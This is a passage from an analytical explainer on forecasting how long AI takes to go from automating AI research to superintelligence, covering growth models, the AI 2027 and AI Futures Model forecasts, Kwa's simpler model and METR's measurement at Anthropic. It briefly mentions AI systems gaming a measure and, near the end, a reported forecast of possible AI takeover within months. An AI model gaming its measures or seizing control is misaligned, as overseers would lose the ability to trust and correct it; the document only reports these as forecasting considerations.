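so there are infinitely many doublings within four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, the computers complete only five doublings in that time. A minimum generation time makes little difference at first and prevents the blow-up completely at the end.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects them to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

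The delay from retraining also depends on how much better each new model is. If each is ten times more efficient than the last and takes three months to train, software still improves ten-thousandfold in a year. But if most of the gap between milestones consists of a few large steps, the gap can't be much shorter than the training runs those steps require.

### Is more efficiency the same as more capability?

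All the models so far treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers of the same ability. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which seems wrong. A company with a million copies of a model that can't choose good research directions may still have to wait for people to choose them.

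He therefore models two kinds of progress. Efficiency determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has taken over, and capability determines what share of research tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow down the research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, which leaves less AI labour for each.

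Capability is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work consists of tasks of each length. On that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he calculated returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, both above the required threshold of 1.

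To allow for the uncertainty in these figures, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Condition | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Capability improves fast enough | 85% |
| Efficiency improves fast enough | 56% |
| Both do, so there is an explosion | 49% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise estimate. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. This finding is more robust because it depends only on which return is lower, not on whether either is above 1. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether there is an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

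In this model, accounting for capability makes an explosion somewhat less likely, but efficiency remains the main obstacle. The model also leaves out experiments and assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it describes the approach to full automation better than what follows. Once AI has reached SAR and does every research task, only the efficiency condition remains.

The usual models may also underestimate progress because they leave out gains in capability. Ord notes that AI could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient, and would presumably do both if that worked better. Tadepalli's model counts better research taste as another efficiency gain once AI can do the task, so it leaves out an explosion in which AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to work on.

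But even unlimited efficiency might not produce superintelligence. Ord gives the example of tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. Performance on these could level off, because much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can verify. The choice of measure also matters, since an infinite average time between mistakes may only mean that a system gets everything right on one kind of task. A forecast of the gap to superintelligence therefore needs some estimate of how software efficiency translates into general ability, which r doesn't provide.

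### Improvements take time to deploy

The formula also assumes that every improvement immediately makes all the AI researchers more productive. In October 2026 Li and colleagues proved what happens if there is a fixed delay D between finding an improvement and using it in research. The AI researchers working today then run on the software of D months ago, while the ideas they are looking for are as hard to find as today's software makes them:

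dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

The proof that this can't blow up is short. Replacing A with B = A^β turns the equation into

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on the software that existed before the start, which is finite, so B can rise only by a finite amount. During the next D months, the right-hand side depends on the values from the first D months, which are also finite, and so on. Any given date comes after a finite number of such periods, so software efficiency is finite on every date. This holds for any r and any delay above zero, even a single day.

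Even with the delay, growth can still be faster than exponential. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the number of doublings completed eventually doubles every 6.4 months. For a more realistic distance, a thousandfold gain, solving the delayed equation numerically for the earlier example gives about 33 months. The same gain would take 15.5 months without the delay, and 45 months if software kept doubling every 4.5 months.

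Li and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover systems in which some feedback is instantaneous, for example if AI researchers could use part of each improvement at once. Ord's result is more general in one respect, in that it allows the delay to change. He shows that progress in separate rounds can blow up only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as in Solomonoff's example. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

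Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. As AI took over more of the research, generation times would fall and the growth rate would rise. Once generation times couldn't fall any further, growth would settle at a constant but very high rate, then eventually flatten as software approached its limits. If each generation doubled software efficiency and took at least a month, the highest sustained rate would be twelve doublings a year, or about a 4,000-fold gain.

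## How is a gap estimated milestone by milestone?

Forecasters can also split takeoff into stages, each ending at a named level of ability, and estimate how long each stage will take. They then have to judge how much research separates one level from the next, which they can't work out from the returns to research. For example, they have to judge how far an AI that matches the best AI researcher is from one that far surpasses the experts in every field. The AI Futures Project made a forecast this way for its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, and replaced it with a larger model of the same kind in December 2025.

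### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or additional computing power. They also estimated how many times faster AI would make software research at the start and end of the stage.

The forecast starts at the superhuman coder and has an extra milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), between SAR and ASI. On a log scale of how much a researcher's work is worth, SIAR is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best researcher is above the median one. The forecast's SAR is also more demanding than the later version, because it has to match the best researcher while working 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.

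| Stage | Median time for humans alone | Research speed-up, start to end | Median time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, but with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The simulated median for the whole gap was about a year, from March 2027 to April 2028. Humans alone would need more than a century, so the forecast depends heavily on the speed-ups.

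Within each stage, the speed-up rises exponentially. If it rises from a to b as the work gets done, a stage that would take humans H years takes

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years.

For the stage from superhuman coder to SAR, that is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months:

| Human work completed | Speed-up | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 months |
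| Third year | 11.2 to 16.7 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth year | 16.7 to 25 | 0.6 months |
| Total | | 4.8 months |

The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR lowers the median gap to 3.4 years of human work, which takes four months at these speed-ups. This matches the forecast's median date for SAR, July 2027.

### How much work is left?

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities for the first stage. They gave a 15% chance that AI good enough to do all the coding can already do the research too. They gave a 25% chance that the missing skills only require new training exercises that need no more computing power than before, which would take humans about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the exercises would need much more computing power, for example because they involve long research projects, and this would take about five years. In the remaining 30% of cases,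 AI would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. They guessed five years for that too, because the field had overcome similar obstacles in years rather than decades.

The estimates for the later stages assume diminishing returns to research. In the central example, it takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best one, so cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap from the best researcher to SIAR is twice as large on a log scale, so cumulative research has to grow by a further factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. That is about 19 more years of research at the 2025 pace.

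If going from the median researcher to the best one takes ten years instead of five, cumulative research doubles in that step. It then has to quadruple, from 20 years to 80, so the second stage needs 60 years of human work instead of 19. The last stage is even more uncertain, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper end was probably too high, but said progress could conceivably slow that much if computing power stayed fixed.

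### How much would AI speed up the work?

The speed-ups are even less certain than the amount of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. They expected most of the benefit to come from using computing power better. With code ready almost immediately, a company could concentrate its chips on the most valuable project, and they thought this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and fewer wasted runs might each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2. After allowing for more elaborate experiments and for the blind spots that copies of one AI would share, they estimated an overall speed-up of 5.8 and rounded it down to 5.

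The same kind of calculation gave 417 for SAR. They rejected this because it felt too high, and relied on two other estimates, 26 and 24. One starts with a company whose researchers work 30 times faster but have the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per unit of thinking time. Small, informal surveys suggested that this would make progress about 7 times faster instead of 30. More copies and greater skill raise the figure, and a lack of diversity among the copies lowers it. The other estimate starts with answers from five current or former employees of leading AI companies.

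If the speed-up at SAR were 417 instead of 25, and still rose tenfold by SIAR, the second stage would take about a week instead of three and a half months. The two estimates that agree are not independent, because both use the same guess about how much more a company would achieve if all its researchers were as good as the best one.

That guess came from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. SIAR is two of these median-to-best steps above SAR, so the estimate multiplies SAR's speed-up of 25 by 3.25², or about ten, to get 250.

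Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to estimate the first two stages. Their combined medians were 0.55 years from superhuman coder to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast. The FutureSearch forecasters expected the second stage to take longer because they expected less help from AI, even though they thought it needed less human work (11.5 years instead of 19). Dividing the median work by the median gap gives an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

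The forecast varied the amount of work at random but kept the speed-ups fixed. Its 80% range was already very wide, but a wide range doesn't necessarily account for the main source of disagreement about short gaps.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the AI 2027 date models. These models forecast the time until the superhuman coder, the milestone where Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast ends and the takeoff forecast begins. titotal mainly objected to the assumption that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes less time than the one before. Under that assumption, task length reaches infinity in a finite time, even if AI can do only very short tasks today. titotal also objected to how the models estimated research speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder.

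In December 2025 the AI Futures Project still considered accelerating growth the best assumption. It argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually reach infinity. But it admitted two errors in how the old date model handled help from AI. A bug made the speed-ups from AI too high on the way to the superhuman coder. The model also didn't account properly for diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed made software improve twice as fast forever. The group found that correcting these errors and choosing a less optimistic path for the speed-ups moved the median date about two years later.

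The gap forecast was less exposed to these errors because it allowed for diminishing returns in its later stages and estimated the speed-up at each milestone separately. But it still depended on an assumption about how the speed-up changed between milestones. If each speed-up stayed at its starting value until the next milestone, the three stages would take about 8, 9 and 5 months instead of 4, 4 and 2. So the gap could be more than twice as long even if all the milestone estimates were correct.

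### The AI Futures Model

The model that replaced the AI 2027 forecasts simulates the dates and the gaps together. It has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The first stage ends at AC. In the original version, METR's time horizon trend determined how much effective compute AC needs.
2. **Automating research taste.** The second stage runs from AC to SAR. It is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly.
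3. **Self-improvement after full automation.** The third stage goes through SIAR, TED-AI and ASI, and continues until AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

The forecaster enters how the company's computing power and human workforce grow. Software progress depends on how many experiments the company can run and how much it learns from each. Coding help mainly increases the number of experiments, until computing power becomes the bottleneck. Better research taste increases what the company learns from each experiment, so it can keep speeding up progress after more code has stopped helping.

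A rapid takeoff in this model therefore requires AI's taste, its skill at choosing experiments, to improve faster than good ideas get harder to find. If better taste alone makes each doubling of the research speed-up take less time than the last, the AI Futures Project calls it a taste-only singularity.

Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power is fixed, effective compute grows only through software. Taste then doubles once for every 1/m doublings of software efficiency, during which ideas get 2^(β/m) times harder to find. Each doubling of the speed-up therefore takes

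2^(β/m) / 2 = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 if m is greater than β.

With Lifland's median inputs, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. Software efficiency has to double about four times before taste doubles once. In that time, ideas get 2.4 times harder to find while taste only doubles, so the next doubling of taste takes 20% longer. The returns to research from the previous section, r, equal m/β, or about 0.79.

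In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before. The difference matters more the further AI has to go. Suppose the first doubling takes two months:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Three doublings | Six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 120% | 7 months | 20 months |

The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a different estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. For the old forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the returns to research from their guess about the first stage. For the new one, the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various measures. That is better evidence, but it depends on research taste following the same pattern as skills that are easier to measure.

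### The gaps it produced

Better taste alone made successive doublings shorter in 38% of the December 2025 simulations with Lifland's inputs. In 17%, the doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast. The model's median gap from superhuman coder to ASI was longer than the old forecast's, but there was still a 38% chance that the gap would be no longer than the old median.

The new model also produced fewer extremely long gaps because it included growth in computing power. If better taste can't sustain the acceleration, the company still gets more chips. The old forecast left out this growth, so progress tended to either take off within months or stall for decades.

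The median simulation took about five years to get from AC to ASI. Lifland adjusted the results towards shorter gaps:

| Time from AC to ASI | Simulations | Lifland's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment is much larger for three years than for one. Lifland made it mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips and with automating the rest of the economy. These changes take longer than software improvements, so they add little to the chance of a gap under a year. But they could bring about ASI within three years even if better taste isn't enough. Lifland also thought that companies with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power.

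Kokotajlo also shifted probability towards shorter gaps, but he trusted the model less for takeoff than for dates. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than new evidence about individual inputs, and he expected little such evidence over the following year.

In August 2026 the group added retraining time to the model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland also raised two estimates about research taste: how quickly AI's taste improves, and how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one. The increases were partly due to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.

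Small changes in these estimates can decide whether progress speeds up or slows down. As a rough calculation, assume that m is proportional to the first estimate and to the logarithm of the second, and keep β and everything else at Lifland's December values:

| Forecaster | Rate at which taste improves (model's units) | Top researcher relative to median | Change in length with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
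| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

The real forecasts differ from these figures because the three forecasters also disagree about other inputs. But the table shows that people can use the same model, hold fairly similar views about taste, and still disagree about whether AI's progress accelerates by itself.

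Halstead also adjusted the gap from AC to TED-AI for things the model leaves out. To allow for automated chip production, he gave each simulation a maximum gap of two, five or ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. This guarantees at least a 50% chance of a gap of five years or less, whatever the model's other inputs. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap, in case some research steps can't be sped up. These round numbers are reasonable guesses, but the longest and shortest gaps in his forecast therefore come partly from his judgment instead of the simulation.

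The November 2026 date forecasts by Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Unless SAR arrives before 2027, that is also the minimum chance that the gap between SAR and TED-AI is under a year. We can't compare this directly with Lifland's earlier 30%, which was for the gap from AC to ASI.

A much simpler approach is to stretch the timeline of the original scenario, AI 2027. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff lasts about a year, so at that pace it would take about eighteen months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the estimated pace had risen to 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to sixteen months. But both estimates were made before AI had automated coding. The pace could change a lot afterwards, and a gap forecast is supposed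 to estimate how much.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built a model with eight parameters as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he objected that the larger model was far too sensitive to its assumption about whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier or harder to achieve. Changing that assumption could move AC from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate it precisely.

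The estimate depends heavily on whether the doubling time changes. Suppose AI can do tasks that take people an hour, and the length of these tasks must double fifteen times to reach about sixteen working years. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI gets there in four years. If every doubling takes six months, it takes seven and a half years, and if each takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes sixteen.

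Kwa avoided time horizons and used the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. In his model, software efficiency S grows at the rate

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

where L is human labour, f is the share of tasks AI has automated and C is computing power. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) determine how much labour and computing power contribute to progress. As in Davidson's model, human labour moves to the tasks that remain, so it counts a hundredfold at 99% automation. With an α of 0.2, that makes progress 2.5 times faster, because research also needs computing power.

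The automated share rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. A parameter v determines how quickly the share rises. If v is 1/3, going from 50% to 99% takes about a million times more effective compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about a thousand times more on top of that.

The median simulation passed 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research as at the start of 2026. Kwa concluded that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s even if it never automates all coding or develops superhuman taste.

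The AI Futures Project accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group called the old method's weaknesses "huge" and gave the most weight to a different trend, how much AI speeds up programmers' work. It also began to use AI companies' revenue growth.

But Kwa's criticism applies to dates more than gaps. The AI Futures Model stops using time horizons directly after AC, and the length of the gap then depends mainly on research taste and computing power. A wrong assumption about time horizons can still affect the gap by moving AC to a year when the company has more or fewer chips. A simpler model of takeoff would also need an estimate of research taste, which has an equally large effect and is harder to measure. Kwa left research taste out of his model, which he described as a forecast of dates, not takeoff.

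### Why similar dates can come with different gaps

With Lifland's median inputs, the AI Futures Model had a superhuman coder arriving in December 2031, within about a year of Kwa's median for 99% automation. Yet the AI Futures Model allows an intelligence explosion and Kwa's doesn't. Once f is close to 100% in Kwa's model, the human share of the work falls in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v. If human labour and computing power stay fixed, software therefore grows at a rate proportional to

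S^(αv − β)

Growth accelerates only if αv is greater than β. The largest values Kwa allows are 0.35 for α and 0.67 for v, which multiply to 0.23, and his smallest β is 0.3. So progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down in every simulation. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and says takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient.

The disagreement is partly about bottlenecks. In Kwa's model, the tasks that AI can't do always limit how much its labour can help. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a researcher who chooses much better experiments can make faster progress even if each experiment still takes as long. This is a good objection to adding up the time researchers now spend on each task, but it supports a short gap only if research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, can improve far beyond that of the best human researchers. They think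 it can, because the best researchers are so much better than the median and show no sign of approaching a limit, but nobody has yet observed an AI with taste at that level.

Forecasters who agree about AI research can still disagree about how quickly AI will learn everything else. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, extending superhuman research ability to all other cognitive work is only half as large a step as going from SAR to SIAR. At the speed-ups they expected by then, that takes roughly two weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect a longer wait usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from other fields, and faster AI research may not make those data much easier to collect. If they are right, TED-AI could still take years even if SAR arrives on schedule.

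Two weeks seems like a much too confident estimate for that step. Some skills will transfer, but an AI may need to see how its decisions turn out in medicine, business or engineering before it can match the best people in those fields. If feedback in one important field took a year to arrive, that delay alone would be as long as the whole takeoff in the AI 2027 forecast.

People can also disagree about how the gap depends on when the first milestone arrives. In the AI Futures Model, the gap tends to be shorter when the first milestone arrives earlier. In 35% of simulations where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, doublings shortened faster than in the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. One reason is that some inputs increase AI's help with research both before and after coding is automated. Another is that the forecasters specified a correlation between how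 quickly coding ability and research taste improve.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this. If AC arrives late, companies will have far more chips by then, and the first methods that work may use them very inefficiently. AI could then find large improvements quickly, which might make the gap extremely short.

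## Does the gap become easier to forecast as the first milestone nears?

As AI gets closer to doing all of a company's research, forecasters can measure how much it already helps, which was a guess in most of the models above. Those measurements should make it easier to forecast the date of SAR. They help forecast the gap after SAR only if progress after SAR depends on things people can measure before it.

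### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

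METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising. The main evidence METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

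That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, since other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. If Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. If other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, the lower figure is less informative about Anthropic.

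METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. A new training method, for example, can speed up progress without any feedback from automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, when AI did far less of the research.

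Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not METR's reasons for the 80% figure, which matters more for the gap. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A faster trend or a single jump?

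The published scores come from few models, so several curves fit them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out this reading.

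They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the earlier rate.

These readings imply different gaps. A jump that came from a larger model won't repeat until the company trains a still larger one, but a rate that has been rising all year may well keep rising. dprkay also noticed that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted named hiring among the biggest factors, and hiring doesn't compound the way automation might.

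Observers disagree about whether some milestones have already passed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November the company said in a stock market filing that it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. A few months of uncertainty about when a milestone arrived matters little for a ten-year gap, but it could be as long as a short gap itself.

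### From a speed-up to a date for SAR

If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7, which they put at five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then forecast SAR in several ways:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
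| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's help with software research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall within a single year. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Several of the methods use Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent, but this is still a large shift towards a narrow range of dates.

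Forecasts of the gap didn't benefit as much. Several of the simple extrapolations ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, so they are of little use for forecasting what happens after SAR. For that, Lifland and colleagues relied on the AI Futures Model. The model draws random inputs for each simulation, and they discarded the simulations that didn't match the speed-up in November.

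Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, there was less than a 4% chance in the model that AI progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, so the surviving simulations are unusual. In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

We could also conclude that the measurement is too high. Suppose METR would report a figure like this half the time if AI really gave at least a 1.7-fold speed-up, and one time in ten if it gave less. Someone who started at 4% should then give the larger speed-up a probability of only

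(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 17%.

Lifland and colleagues instead treated the surprise mainly as a fault in their model, and looked for inputs and assumptions that could explain it. This was reasonable because METR had direct access to the company's data. But if the model was wrong about the speed-up before SAR, it may also be wrong about what happens afterward.

### Why a second measurement helps

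A single speed-up figure measures how fast progress is now, but the gap depends on how quickly the speed-up grows. When Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, their model forecast slower progress. Without that requirement, simulations that reached 1.7 in November had typically been below 1.2 in May and grown faster.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Subtract 1 from the speed-up to get the extra speed that AI provides, which was 0.7 in November. Assume that this extra speed grows exponentially, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does for AI's help with coding. The AI 2027 forecast put the speed-up at 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for SAR, so the last column is a crude estimate of the gap between them:

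| Speed-up in May | Extra speed doubles every | From November to a speed-up of 5 | From 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 31 months | 32 months |

All three rows match the November figure, yet the gap in the last row is eight times as long as in the first. Someone with only the November measurement couldn't choose between the three rows.

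The second measurement also has to be accurate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If AI causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is 1.24 or 2.6. Starting from 1.2 in May, the extra speed then doubles every 23 months at the lower figure and every two months at the higher one. Adding a second rough measurement therefore narrows the range of possible gaps only slightly. Testing whether the growth is exponential would take at least three measurements.

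### What the speed-up leaves open

Davidson explains why the same evidence can reveal a lot about dates but less about the gap. AI can keep accelerating its own development only if better AI provides more research labour, that labour produces more research even if computing power stays fixed, and that research produces better AI.

Davidson thinks the evidence is strongest for the extra labour, because a moderate rise in capability recently increased labour by a large amount. Cotra estimates that it increased about tenfold. If software improvements alone doubled the pace of overall progress, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for doubts about METR's figures. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra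 raises the factor to about 10. Anthropic staff informally report an increase in labour of about 12 times.

The evidence on computing power is weaker. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power could still set in later. In the formula for combining researchers and experiments, the speed-up can't exceed 2 if ρ is −1, 4 if ρ is −0.5 or 32 if ρ is −0.2. A speed-up of 2 is evidence against the lowest limit, but it doesn't show whether the limit is 4 or 32, and the gap depends heavily on that limit.

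We can also use these figures to estimate α, the power to which Kwa's model raises human labour. If a twelvefold increase in labour makes software improve 2 to 3 times as fast, α is between 0.28 and 0.44, while the highest value Kwa allowed was 0.35. Even with α at 0.44 and the fastest rise in automation he considered, the model falls just short of the point where progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, α is higher and progress could pass that point. The measurements therefore give some information about the gap, but they put α close to the threshold, where small errors matter most.

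Davidson notes that some of the recent acceleration may have come from research becoming more productive, for example through reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from trial and error. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should therefore raise their estimate of how much each unit of research achieves. More productive research would also make an intelligence explosion more likely.

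### Skills that are hard to measure

METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model to see what difference this could make.

In ronbodkin's version, researchers test ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. Part of the improvement carries over to the larger run, and part of what carries over has real value beyond a better score. AI can practise judging what will carry over, because the results of the larger run soon show whether it was right. Judging what will have real value is much harder, since that requires real-world tests and a way to catch systems that game the measure.

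In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for judging what carries over, but assumes only 0.5 for judging real value. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, rather than in June 2027 as it does when both rates are 3.

Counting from November 2026, the wait is seven months in one case and 27 in the other. We can't learn which rate is right from a benchmark of well-specified tasks, however accurate the benchmark is. The 0.5 is an assumption too, so the model doesn't show that the later date is more likely. Under this model, though, forecasters could agree completely about METR's results and still disagree by 20 months about when TED-AI will arrive.

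In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) is more confident that progress on checkable problems will carry over. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

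Patel doesn't think today's models are close to ready for every office job. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that their lack of basic learning abilities does limit their productivity, so his short gap depends on automated researchers solving this problem quickly. He thinks automated AI research could be months away, but his range for expert-level AI is still about three years wide.

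Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's report. He says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. He also thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of the report must have made a mistake earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. This is a fair criticism of speed-up forecasts, but correctly expecting a twofold speed-up is weak evidence that someone also knows what happens after SAR, because the same speed-up today is compatible with quite different views of the gap.

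Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who proposed the 2018 test for slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical.

### How much could better measurement help?

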